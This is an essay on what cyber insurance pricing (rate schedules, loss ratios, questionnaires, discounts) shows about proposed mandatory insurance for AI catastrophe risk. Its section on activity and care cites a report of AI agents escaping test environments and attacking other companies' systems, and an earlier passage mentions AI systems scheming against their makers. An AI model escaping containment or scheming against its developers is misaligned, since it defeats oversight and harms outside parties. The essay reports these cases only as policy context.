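# What cyber insurance shows about pricing AI catastrophe

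## What would a premium have to do to carry information about risk?

Mandatory catastrophe insurance is one proposal for governing frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A law would require each developer to insure against harm on the scale of mass death or many billions of dollars. The developer would pay an insurer a premium, usually for a year of cover. If insurers charged a dangerous company more than a careful one, the premium would work as a charge on risk that no government office had to calculate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) defends a mandate of this kind. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion, though the company did not fund the research.

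The argument for compulsory insurance begins with a gap in ordinary liability law, which can make a developer pay for a disaster only up to what the company owns. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for the damage it may cause. Such a firm has too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes. An insurer that had to cover those outcomes, and hold capital against them, would need to price the risk in advance.

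Insurance for AI risk is too new to have a track record, so its supporters and critics both turn to cyber insurance, which covers losses when computer systems are attacked or fail. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) identify several features the two risks share. Firms keep many incidents private, the threat changes faster than the loss record, and outsiders struggle to judge how good a firm's safeguards are. Many organisations also depend on the same few suppliers, so one failure could cause losses for many policyholders at once.

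Cyber insurers have had time to make and correct some mistakes. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) dates the market's experimental stage from 1997, though some broader policies, such as those that protected banks against fraud, already covered computer crime. The market is still small. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* forecasts premiums of $16.4bn worldwide in 2026, about two-thirds of that in North America. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* gives nearly $15bn for 2025 and around $28bn for 2030, which would require annual growth of about 13%. Swiss Re puts annual growth since 2022 at 5%.

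However, cyber insurance is an imperfect stand-in for AI catastrophe insurance. Firms choose whether to buy cyber insurance. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large corporations do, against 5–10% of the smallest businesses. Cyber insurers also face attackers who study defences and adapt to them. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) expects less of this adaptation with AI, unless AI systems scheme against their makers.

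### The parts of a premium

An insurer starts by estimating how often claims will come (frequency) and how much each will cost (severity). Gen Re, which sells insurance to insurers, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 mid-sized firms each pay $15,000 a year for a cyber policy. About 2% of them suffer a contained incident each year, such as ransomware on a single network, and the average claim costs $250,000. The insurer therefore expects 200 claims totaling $50m, or $5,000 per policy.

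The other $10,000 covers profit, expenses such as staff, brokers' commissions and claims handling, and a risk load. The risk load compensates the insurer for uncertainty in its estimates and for the capital it holds against bad years. Each policy in the illustration has a limit of $2m, the most that the insurer will pay. The limits across the portfolio total $20bn, while the premiums total $150m. If a tenth of the clients claimed their full limit after a single event, the insurer would owe $2bn. Insurers pass on some of this exposure by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, and they recover its cost through the premiums they charge.

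Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021), in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, compress the calculation into one line:

premium = λ × expected payout

Here λ, the loading factor, is at least 1 and reflects whatever the insurer charges on top of expected claims. In the Gen Re portfolio it is 3. The expected payout depends on the contract as well as the danger. The client bears the loss up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest, up to a maximum payment called the limit.

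An outsider can use a premium to work out the highest chance the insurer could be assigning to a loss that exhausts the policy. Unless the insurer is selling at a loss, the premium is at least as large as the expected payout, which is at least the limit multiplied by the yearly chance of a loss that exhausts it. The insurer's own estimate of that chance therefore cannot be higher than the premium divided by the limit, which is called the rate on line. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. An insurer that charges 0.5% must expect that client to exhaust its policy no more than once in 200 years, and one that charges 0.05%, no more than once in 2,000.

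The method fails for losses above the policy limit. Woods and colleagues point out that the insurer pays the same whether a loss exceeds the limit by a dollar or by a billion, so its price need not reflect the difference. They used 6,828 prices from 26 insurers' price schedules to infer the cyber losses that a retailer with $50m of revenue should expect. One of those schedules supplied 99.2% of the estimated chance of a loss above $100m, and they acknowledge that their estimates for losses that large were extrapolation. Such losses do happen. Swiss Re estimates that large American corporations buy $120m of cover on average, and its claims database contains about ten losses a year above that figure. AI losses could exceed policy limits by far more, but a policy with a $2bn limit has the same expected payout whether the disaster it covers would cost $2bn or $2tn.

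A premium also doesn't reflect the risk of losses the policy excludes, because the insurer expects to pay nothing for them and has no reason to charge for them. A sublimit has partly the same effect, since it caps the payment for one named kind of loss. Gen Re gives the example of a $2m policy that pays at most $100,000 when the damage comes from a shared software supplier.

A premium also depends on whose losses the policy covers. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and liability (third-party) cover pays when other people hold the policyholder responsible for theirs. Cyber policies often combine them. According to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, the largest part of a cyber claim is commonly business interruption, a first-party loss. An AI catastrophe would fall mostly on outsiders, so a mandate would have to concern liability,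 and the premium would depend on what insurers expect courts to make their clients pay. Where victims cannot prove fault, or the law caps damages, the premium could accurately reflect those expected payments and still be far below the expected harm.

### Market, activity and care

A premium carries risk information if it reveals something about expected loss. That information can concern the whole market, the scale and sector of a firm's activity, or the care the firm takes. A premium may be a good guide to one of these and useless for another.

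Premiums carry market information if insurers collect about enough in total to pay the eventual claims, plus a reasonable margin. The usual check is the loss ratio, which is claims paid and reserved divided by premiums earned. It is 33% in the Gen Re illustration. The rating agency AM Best put it at 53% for American cyber insurance in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). If AI catastrophe premiums were right in total, legislators and investors could see whether the danger was a minor cost or a serious one, the industry would pay for it in advance, and insurers would be more likely to have the money when victims claimed. The total would not show which developers posed the most risk.

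Activity is how much of a risky thing a firm does, and care is how cautiously it does it. In Trout's example of driving, activity is the number of miles driven and care is the caution taken per mile. Insurers can easily track activity through proxies, which are traits such as revenue or industry that are simple to check and stand in for the risk itself. A premium that rises with the scale of deployment discourages a developer from expanding faster than the danger warrants, and Trout argues that even this crude pricing could slow a race between AI companies. It works only if the proxy rises and falls with the danger, which is not assured for AI. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Tests bring in no revenue, so a premium based on sales would not have reflected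 this risk.

Care means the precautions a developer takes, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, restricting who can use it, and guarding it against theft. Only a premium that responds to care gives a firm a financial reason to become safer while doing the same amount of business. When a firm adopts a safeguard that works, its premium should fall by about as much as its expected loss. This is hard to achieve because the insurer has to inspect its clients and know which safeguards are effective.

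### Two firms and one safeguard

Suppose two developers each face a possible loss of $1bn. The annual chance is 0.1% for Firm A and 1% for Firm B, so their expected annual losses are $1m and $10m. Leave out expenses, profit and risk load for now, and assume that the policy would pay the whole loss. An insurer that cannot tell the firms apart charges each $5.5m. It collects $11m, which is the correct total, so the market information is perfect.

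Firm B can buy a safeguard for $3m a year that would bring its risk down to Firm A's level and cut its expected loss by $9m. The purchase is worthwhile for society, but the insurer does not see the safeguard, so B's premium stays at $5.5m and B saves nothing on its insurance. If the insurer prices each firm separately, the safeguard lowers B's premium from $10m to $1m, which leaves B $6m better off after paying for the safeguard.

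If B has no insurance, the comparison changes again and depends on how much B has to lose. The table shows B's yearly position in four situations. In the second, B owns only $200m.

| Firm B's situation | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Gain after paying $3m for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, able to pay $1bn | $10m | $1m | $6m |
| Uninsured, with assets of $200m | $2m | $0.2m | –$1.2m |
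| Insured, same premium as Firm A | $5.5m | $5.5m | –$3m |
| Insured, priced separately | $10m | $1m | $6m |

B has $200m in assets, so it is judgment-proof. The safeguard would save it only $1.8m a year in expected losses of its own, and it will not pay $3m for that. Pricing each firm separately gives B the incentive to buy the safeguard, which is the case for a mandate. A flat premium removes even the $1.8m saving. Insurers call this moral hazard, meaning that a firm has less incentive to take care once somebody else bears the loss. B might still buy the safeguard to protect its reputation, or because the insurer refuses to cover firms without it, but doing so would not lower its premium. Firm A pays $5.5m to cover $1m of expected loss, so it would probably leave a voluntary market. Under a mandate it would have to stay and subsidise its more dangerous rival.

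An insurer could not tell the two firms apart by waiting for claims. Firm B has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss and Firm A about 99%, so a loss-free decade is weak evidence of safety. If the insurer somehow learned that the pool had become safer and lowered the common price, B's share of the $9m improvement in a pool of ten firms would be only $0.9m, well short of what it paid.

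Putting the risk load back in makes the premium harder to interpret. Suppose the insurer sets aside $1bn of capital for each firm, and its investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk. Each premium rises by $50m, so A now pays $51m and B pays $60m. The $9m difference remains, so B still gains from the safeguard. But someone who saw only the two premiums would think the firms were about equally risky, when B is ten times as dangerous as A. If investors wanted 6% instead of 5%, both premiums would rise by another $10m, which is more than the entire difference in risk between the firms. An insurer that used the same capital to back many unrelated policies could charge less, but for rare and enormous losses, much of the premium is likely to pay for capital.

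Trout expects that insurers with large sums at stake would model catastrophic AI risk, monitor developers and insist on safeguards, if the law gives them the right role. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to struggle as cyber insurers have, basing premiums mostly on revenue and sector and hesitating to write large policies against catastrophe. Trout agrees that insurers left to themselves would exclude AI catastrophe from their policies, and concedes that pricing may be better at limiting how much a developer does than at making it more careful.

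## How do cyber insurers set a price with little loss data?

Cyber insurers set prices by multiplying together a few numbers that they had estimated, borrowed from other kinds of insurance or copied from competitors. When they began selling policies, they had nothing comparable to a car insurer's records of how many cars of each type crashed last year and what the repairs cost. Two decades later, many still told regulators that they had no credible loss history.

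### Why loss records were thin

American state laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but not most other cyber incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff note that victims of ransomware, espionage and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system with traffic until it stops working) mostly kept quiet, because publicity could damage their reputation or attract lawsuits and regulators. Insurers therefore had some evidence about losses from data breaches and almost none about other losses, so most early cyber policies covered little besides data breaches.

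Even the public breach reports were hard to turn into a price. An insurer can calculate a frequency from a count of breaches only if it also knows how many firms could have suffered one, and Woods and colleagues note that this number is usually missing. Many studies of the reports also measured stolen records rather than dollars. Three studies that did measure dollars, using databases of companies' operational losses, found average losses of $41m to $66m per incident but medians of only $1.5m to $4.7m. A few very large losses dominated the averages, and the databases contained a disproportionate share of large companies, whose losses are more likely to become public. A different set of 921 incidents had an average loss of $7.84m and a median of $250,000. An insurer quoting for a regional retailer had little basis for choosing among these figures.

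Old claims data also went out of date quickly, because attackers change their methods when defences improve. This is why the ransomware surge of 2019 and 2020 caught insurers unprepared. Claims files often omitted which safeguards the client had in place at the time of the incident. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the lawyers insurers provide to oversee investigations sometimes don't want that information recorded, in case it comes out in a later lawsuit.

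### Pooled claims and compulsory reports

One remedy is for insurers to share their records. A single insurer may see only a few large losses, but it has a commercial reason to keep its data from rivals. In 2021 a group of insurers set up CyberAcuView to pool data on cyber incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a model for a shared database of AI incidents. The database would combine insurers' records with public reports, which makes sense because claims data alone omit incidents at uninsured firms.

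The other remedy is to make companies report incidents. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

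These duties are not yet in force. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed its target of finishing by September 2026, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November. The rule will likely take effect early in 2027, nearly five years after the law passed, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

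Schwarcz and Wolff argue that reporting could have started twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers would collect the data themselves. CIRCIA will probably help insurers estimate the frequency of incidents more than their severity. A company that reports within 72 hours will seldom know what the incident will cost, although it must file supplements as it learns more. The reports go to CISA, so insurers will see only what the agency shares.

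### What insurers told regulators

Much of what outsiders know about cyber pricing comes from documents that American insurers must file with state regulators. A filing can include the policy wording, the questionnaire for applicants and a rate schedule, which sets out the formula and tables used to calculate the premium. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Many were incomplete. The researchers found 69 distinct rate schedules, 34 distinct questionnaires and 56 explanations of where the rates came from. The study has no rate schedules from the less regulated market where insurers also sell cyber policies.

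State laws forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, so insurers had to justify their rates. One said it could not rely on its own claims because it had "not experienced any claims over the past three years". Another estimated how often losses would occur from a 2011 survey of computer crime and a second survey. It based some of its estimates of their size on a business-school journal from 2003 and the going rates for computer repairs. A third estimated how cyber claims would grow over time from ten years of claims under fiduciary policies, which cover people who manage money for others. It chose those policies because they had similar limits and it expected cyber claims to develop in a similar way.

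Several insurers started from their competitors' rates. Insurance professionals told the researchers that this was common and appropriate. It can be sensible, because a rival that has sold policies for years may have learned from its claims. But if the rival also copied its rates, ten insurers with similar prices may have no more evidence between them than one.

### From base rate to premium

Nineteen of the 69 schedules charged a flat rate, four of them with some variation by broad hazard group. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues on the same research, reproduces one flat-rate calculation. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It reserved 35% of the premium for "profit load" (the schedule's term), so it divided $99.60 by 0.65 and charged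 $153. The loading factor, λ, was therefore about 1.5. Every small business that bought this cover paid the same $153, regardless of how well it protected itself.

The other 50 schedules started with a base rate, which depended on the company's size, and multiplied it by a series of factors. In one schedule from the slides, the base rate was $5,000 for a company with assets of up to $100m and $45,000 for one with $75bn to $100bn. The larger company's base rate was nine times as high, though it had at least 750 times the assets.

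The insurer next multiplies the price by a factor for the customer's industry. In one table in the slides, this factor is 0.85 for accountants, farms and builders, 1.00 for non-profit organisations, and 1.20 for schools, data aggregators and medical services. Insurers disagreed about which industries were the most dangerous, and even about how to define them. The insurer then adjusts the price for the limit and deductible. In one schedule, $10m of cover costs about 4.8 times as much as $1m, because the insurer expects few losses to use up the larger limit.

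Of the 50 base-rate schedules, 39 also took account of security. One California insurer asked whether the applicant had a written information security policy, and whether it reviewed the policy at least once a year. The insurer applied a factor of 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, and 1.10 to 1.20 if both were no. The underwriter, who decides whether to accept a client and on what terms, chose the exact factor within the range. The final formula in another California filing multiplied the base rate by up to eleven factors, including the type of data the client held, its payment-card controls and its past claims.

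Woods and colleagues reproduce part of a schedule. For example, a retailer with $50m of revenue wants $1m of liability cover and will bear the first $25,000 of any loss. Its base rate is $5,225. The factors are 1 for the $1m limit, 0.95 for the $25,000 deductible and 1 for the retailer's hazard class.

premium = $5,225 × 1 × 0.95 × 1 = $4,964

The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others as they were.

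| Change | Premium | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,964 | – |
| Limit of $3m | $6,180 | +24% |
| Deductible of $100,000 | $4,285 | –14% |
| Revenue of $10m or less | $1,818 | –63% |
| Hazard class 1 instead of 2 | $3,991 | –20% |
| Hazard class 4 instead of 2 | $9,456 | +91% |

For a rough comparison, the California insurer's security-policy factors would move this premium to $3,971 at best and $5,957 at worst. A schedule with several such modifiers could move it further, because the modifiers are multiplied together. The schedules contain no evidence on whether applicants with good answers have fewer claims.

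### Working backwards from prices to losses

A rate schedule also contains information about large losses, because it gives prices for several limits. Raising the limit from $1m to $2m adds one slice of cover, the second million dollars the insurer might pay. The extra premium depends on how likely the insurer thinks a claim is to reach that slice. The retailer's schedule has four slices.

| Slice of the insurer's payment | Premium for the slice | Premium divided by size of slice |
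|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | $4,016 | 0.80% |
| $500,000 to $1m | $948 | 0.19% |
| $1m to $2m | $655 | 0.07% |
| $2m to $3m | $561 | 0.06% |

The last column shows the rate on line for each slice, which is the highest yearly chance the insurer could be assigning to a claim that reaches a typical point within the slice. For a payment of around $2.5m, that chance is at most about once in 1,800 years.

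Woods and colleagues carried out a more formal version of this exercise on 26 schedules filed in California, which they selected from 131 filings after dropping flat rates and other unsuitable types. They calculated what each insurer would charge the same hypothetical retailer for every combination of limit and deductible on offer. This produced the 6,828 prices. For each insurer they then looked for a loss distribution, a curve giving the chance of each size of loss, that would explain the prices. A candidate curve implies an expected payout for every policy:

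expected payout = ∫ (x − D) f(x) dx, from D to D + L, plus L × P(x > D + L)

D is the deductible, L is the limit, x is the loss and f(x) is its probability density. The integral covers losses that the policy pays in full above the deductible, and the last term covers losses that use up the limit. A program compared these payouts with the filed prices, adjusted the curve, and repeated this until the error stopped shrinking. The researchers tried six families of curves, kept the best fit for each insurer, and averaged the 26 results, much as the statistician Francis Galton averaged fairgoers' guesses about the size of an ox. They called the average the County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution.

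The average curve implies that the retailer has a 2.3% chance each year of a cyber liability loss between $100,000 and $10m, and an expected loss of $428,000 a year. The 2.3% is better supported, because most of the 26 insurers sold limits of at least $10m and so had to set prices for losses in that range. The expected loss is much less reliable because losses below $10m contribute only about $30,000 of it, while losses of $1bn to $10bn contribute 54%, even though the retailer's revenue is only $50m. Nearly all of that 54% comes from the single schedule that also dominated the estimates above $100m.

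The insurers' base premiums for liability cover also varied widely, from $1,196 to $21,084, though some of that gap may reflect differences in policy wording. Sixteen of the 26 price sets best fitted a gamma curve, on which very large losses are rare, and these implied an average expected loss of about $51,000. The one set that best fitted a Weibull curve, with a much heavier tail, implied $6.3m. Much of that difference comes from how the two curves behave above the largest limit on sale, where there are no prices to fit them to, so it doesn't show that one insurer thought the retailer over a hundred times as risky as the others did.

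We cannot tell from prices alone how much of a premium covers expected claims and how much is loading. Woods and colleagues set λ to 1, which counts the insurers' expenses and profit as losses, and they acknowledge that this makes their estimates too high. If the true λ were 3, as in the portfolio of 10,000 firms described earlier, every loss would be a third as likely as they estimated.

The method can at best show what insurers believed, including their mistakes. Averaging many guesses, as Galton did with fairgoers, removes errors only to the extent that the guesses are independent, and Romanosky and colleagues found that insurers looked at each other's rates. Woods and colleagues recognise the danger of groupthink, but argue that an insurer which thinks its rivals charge too much can cut its price and win their customers. This competition corrects overpricing sooner than underpricing,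 since an insurer that charges too little may go for years without a large claim.

The study shows more about how insurers price a client's level of activity than about how they price the care it takes. Some insurers charge their largest clients 100 times as much as their smallest, which is direct evidence of how they think risk grows with revenue. The study doesn't show how security affects prices, because the researchers set all the security modifiers to 1. They had little choice, since the values depend on each underwriter's judgement and often range from 0.75 to 1.25. The prices clients paid could therefore differ considerably from the filed ones.

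### How insurers inspect their clients

Early cyber insurers examined applicants closely. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes application forms that asked for intrusion test results and the IT director's résumé, followed by a full physical and technical inspection. Such an inspection is hard to justify for a policy with a $4,964 premium.

Questionnaires are far cheaper. The 34 that Romanosky and colleagues studied had a median of 26 questions, and the longest had almost 70. They focused on the amount and type of sensitive data the applicant held, with comparatively few questions about its technology. Many asked whether the applicant had a security policy but not what was in it. Only one asked how much the applicant spent on security.

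Applicants may also give false answers to get a discount. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models this as a game in which the insurer must decide when an audit is worth its cost. In the filings behind the study, an information company with $40m of revenue paid $3,630 and could get up to 25% off, or about $900. Auditing every such applicant could easily cost more than the discount. The insurer can instead wait for a claim and check the client's answers then, which saves money but doesn't correct the price beforehand.

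Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in 2025 that many insurers still used questionnaires in place of more accurate methods, because brokers and clients resist intrusive checks and can take their business elsewhere. The insurer Cowbell asks as few as four questions for one of its products for smaller companies and quotes some renewals automatically. Simple rate tables are also still in use. The Trust's *Cyber* (2025), a rating plan for American psychologists, sets prices by headcount and coverage limit. A practice of one or two people pays $1,175 for $1m of cover, and one with more than 40 pays $3,325.

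Insurers can now check some answers on an application without visiting the client. At-Bay's *Cyber Renewal Insurance Application* (2025) asks for the usual revenue, industry, headcount and security controls, but also for the company's websites and email domains. From a list of domains, an insurer can find many of the systems a company exposes to the internet and scan them for outdated software or login pages that anyone can reach. These scans cost little once the insurer has the tools, and they can run throughout the year, so the insurer can warn a client about a new weakness before the next renewal. They reveal much less about the inside of the network, such as whether backups work or which employees have access to sensitive files.

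A cloud provider can see some of what an outside scan misses, because its customers' systems run on its machines. With a customer's permission, it can tell the insurer how that customer has set up encryption or access controls. Woods and Wolff include partnerships with cloud companies among the forms of cyber risk transfer that emerged in the previous decade. The data cover only what the customer runs with that provider, but they don't depend on the customer's description of its security.

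Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to form similar partnerships with frontier developers, which could supply data on how a policyholder uses their models and what controls it has. That could work for a bank or a hospital that buys access to a model. But with catastrophe cover, the developer itself would be the policyholder, so it would be supplying the data used to set its own premium.

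## Do cyber premiums reward firms that are better protected?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss what was holding back the cyber insurance market. The department wanted more companies to buy cover because it expected insurers to make them safer. People install smoke detectors to qualify for fire insurance and drive carefully to keep their car premiums down, and officials hoped companies would improve their computer security for the same reasons. Insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked and offer discounts to clients that used them. They could also revise their requirements every year, much faster than a government can pass a regulation.

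Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) tell this history in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* and conclude that the plan failed. The market grew, but they argue that most insurers never learned to set premiums according to how well a firm is protected.

### Why a safer firm may pay the same

Their argument starts with the questionnaire, in which an insurer asks whether a company encrypts its data, updates its software regularly and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. A company can truthfully answer yes to all three and still be easy to attack. It may have encrypted the data badly, or forgotten to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. Its settings may also change after the insurer has read the form.

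Insurers that fear losing clients avoid the technical inspections that would find more of these weaknesses, and most base premiums on revenue and sector instead. Companies learn that better security will not lower their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff add that if a client invests in security anyway, the insurer benefits most, because it collects the same premium and pays fewer claims.

Relying on a questionnaire can weaken even a discount the insurer means to give. Suppose multi-factor authentication, properly set up, cuts a firm's yearly chance of a claim from 4% to 2%, but 30% of the firms that report using it have set it up so badly that it does nothing. The claim rate among all firms that report using it is then 2.6%, so the insurer measures a 35% reduction instead of the 50% that a proper setup provides. If it bases the discount on that 35%, firms with a proper setup get too small a discount,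 and the rest get one they haven't earned. A firm that has already answered yes saves nothing on its premium by fixing a bad setup.

However, most of the rate schedules described in the previous section adjusted premiums for security, though modestly compared with their adjustments for size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore go too far when they write that premiums will stay the same whatever a company does.

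Insured firms also have reasons to protect themselves besides a lower premium. Trout and colleagues report that cyber policies cover only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. A company that expects to bear the other 72% still has a strong incentive to take care, even if its insurer charges everyone the same. An AI developer whose policy paid for nearly all the harm the developer caused to others would have much less of this incentive, so flat pricing could do more damage under an AI insurance mandate than it has in cyber insurance.

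### Evidence lost to lawyers

Insurers could correct their prices over time if they learned from each claim which safeguards had failed. But the way they respond to incidents often prevents this. A client that discovers an attack calls the insurer's hotline, and the insurer brings in a lawyer, known as a breach coach, from an approved panel. The lawyer hires the forensic investigators. Because the investigators work under the lawyer's direction, the client can argue that legal privilege protects their findings from disclosure to people suing over the breach.

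In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) argue that lawyers dominate incident response partly because of this promise of confidentiality. The study draws on interviews with lawyers and with security, risk and insurance professionals. According to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lawyers also influence the security assessments companies commission before any breach. Some lawyers said they tried to prevent reports that showed glaring vulnerabilities, such as those that marked problems in red, although an underwriter would want such a report before setting a price.

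A court ruling against the bank Capital One made lawyers more cautious. In 2019 thieves took the personal data of 100 million of its customers, some of whom sued. A federal court ordered the bank to give the plaintiffs its forensic report on the incident. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes how lawyers responded by further restricting what forensic firms put in writing, including their recommendations. The breached company then learns less about how to prevent another attack, and its insurer learns less about which safeguards work.

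In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined the influence of insurers and lawyers through 69 expert interviews, data on commercial relationships and an online workshop to check the results. Interviews are a good way to find out what lawyers do and why, but they are less useful for estimating how many claims files lack the relevant facts, or how much more accurate premiums would be if the files were complete.

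The optimists agree with the critics on this point. Trout writes that insurers sometimes supply lawyers who stop forensic firms from sharing their findings even with the policyholder. He thinks only changes in the law can fix this, such as disclosure rules and clearer rules on who is liable. Trout and colleagues also propose that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. This would help insurers price future policies, but the client would have to create a document that could lose it a lawsuit, and the insurer would have to pay if that happened.

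Insurers can sometimes learn from claims despite litigation. American anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s, and their professional society worked with insurers to pool confidential claims files and look for common causes. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and many people credit the claims project with much of the improvement. Anaesthetists had an easier problem than cyber insurers because they perform similar procedures on many patients and do not face attackers who adapt to defeat new safeguards.

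### Do safeguards predict claims?

To price a safeguard, an insurer needs to compare clients that have it with otherwise similar clients that do not. Some widely quoted figures lack this comparison. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no proper access controls for their AI systems. An insurer cannot infer from this how much access controls reduce the risk without knowing what share of the companies that had no breach also lacked them. If that share was also 97%, the breach rate would be 13% with or without the controls.

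Claims studies by insurers can have a similar gap. Allianz's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) finds that clients' own decisions significantly affected the size of the loss in over 80% of large claims. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Claims Severity Drops 50% as Threats Shifting to Smaller Targets* links this result to basic controls, including software updates, multi-factor authentication and dividing a network so that an intruder can't easily move through it. But a sample of large claims leaves out companies whose safeguards prevented a large claim, so it can help explain why some losses grew, but it can't show how much less often well-protected clients claim.

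Allianz also writes that good detection and response can make a claim 1,000 times cheaper. That may well be true when a company stops an attack on the first day that would otherwise have caused weeks of lost business. The average saving for a company that buys detection software would be smaller, because many attacks would never have become so expensive. Allianz sells cyber insurance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its advice works.

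External scans compare clients more directly, because an insurer can scan them all in the same way and then see which ones claim. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that better risk selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%. A cut of that size would lower the American market's 2025 loss ratio from 53% to about 45%. Gallagher Re does business with insurers, and its estimate concerns what an insurer could gain by choosing its clients better.

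It is easier for an insurer to pick low-risk clients than to design discounts that lower risk. Suppose companies with outdated website software make more claims because their IT departments are badly run. An insurer can profitably avoid these companies without knowing why they claim more. But if it offers a discount for updating the software, some companies will do that and change nothing else, so their scan results will improve while their risk may hardly change. A discount reduces losses only if the safeguard itself prevents them, and an insurer needs complete claims files to find out whether it does.

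### What a 25% discount is worth

Trout and colleagues write that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to clients with excellent security. Two of the three sources they cite are the study of filings and the paper on audits described in the previous section. Those two are evidence of what insurers' formulas allowed, but not of how many clients received the full discount. In the third, the insurer Coalition announced premium credits for customers who use managed detection and response, a service in which specialists watch a client's systems for attacks.

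A 25% discount can be too generous from one insurer and too small from another, depending on how much of the premium goes to claims. In the Gen Re example, the client pays $15,000 and the insurer expects to pay $5,000 in claims. A 25% discount is worth $3,750, so it would be fair for a safeguard that prevented three-quarters of the expected losses. In the flat-rate filing from the slides, the premium was $153 and the expected loss was $99.60, so a 25% discount would be about $38, which would be fair for a safeguard that prevented 38% of the expected losses.

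The discount also has to be large enough to influence a firm's security decisions. For the retailer in the previous section, which pays $4,964 a year, a 25% discount would save $1,241. That could help pay for multi-factor authentication, but it would cover very little of a security specialist's salary.

### Insurers with low loss ratios

Trout and colleagues argue more broadly that insurers can tell good security from bad. They use data on the 20 cyber insurance groups with the largest market shares, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents American state insurance regulators. The quartile with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29%. They describe this as an eight-year average, though the chart covers only the seven years from 2018 to 2024. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware claims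 surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that disciplined insurers had fewer and smaller claims.

Each quarter contains five insurers, grouped by loss ratio, the very result the grouping is supposed to explain. If the insurers are sorted again every year, the best five will look good even if none has any special skill. If all 20 were equally good and their loss ratios differed only by luck, following a bell curve, the best five would average about 1.2 standard deviations below the market average and the worst five about 1.2 above. A standard deviation of 22 points would then produce the whole 2019 gap.

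Luck can vary by that much in a small portfolio, but not in a large one made up of small, independent risks. Under the usual assumption that claims arrive at random, there is an upper bound:

standard deviation of loss ratio ≤ expected loss ratio × √(policy limit ÷ total expected claims)

For the Gen Re portfolio, the standard deviation can be at most 33% × √($2m ÷ $50m), or about 7 points. With a tenth as many policies, it could reach 21 points. Very large policies, or attacks that hit many clients at once, would raise it further. So some of the gap among the 20 largest groups is probably not due to chance, but it could reflect several things besides their clients' security.

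Insurers' loss ratios can differ because of price. If an insurer charges 50% more than a rival for the same policies and has the same claims, its loss ratio will be 40% when the rival's is 60%. An insurer can also lower its ratio by offering narrower cover. The gap may have widened in 2020 simply because every insurer's loss ratio rose by the same proportion. A 40% rise would have turned a gap of 53 points into one of 74, even if no insurer had improved relative to the others.

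Following the same insurers from year to year would be a better test, because the same five are unlikely to be lucky every time. Trout and colleagues mention that Beazley and Corvus, two specialist insurers that help clients improve their security, report similarly low ratios. Corvus announced a ratio of 36% in 2023 and called it "industry-leading". But insurers are more likely to publicise good results than bad ones, so two examples are not enough to tell whether the advantage lasts.

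Even if an insurer's losses are low because its clients are well protected, a low loss ratio doesn't show that those clients pay lower premiums. In the hypothetical example in the table below, a safeguard cuts a client's expected claims from $5,000 to $2,500. The insurer can respond in three ways.

| Client and price | Expected claims | Premium | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $5,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
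| Safeguard, no discount | $2,500 | $10,000 | 25% |
| Safeguard, discount equal to the fall in claims | $2,500 | $7,500 | 33% |
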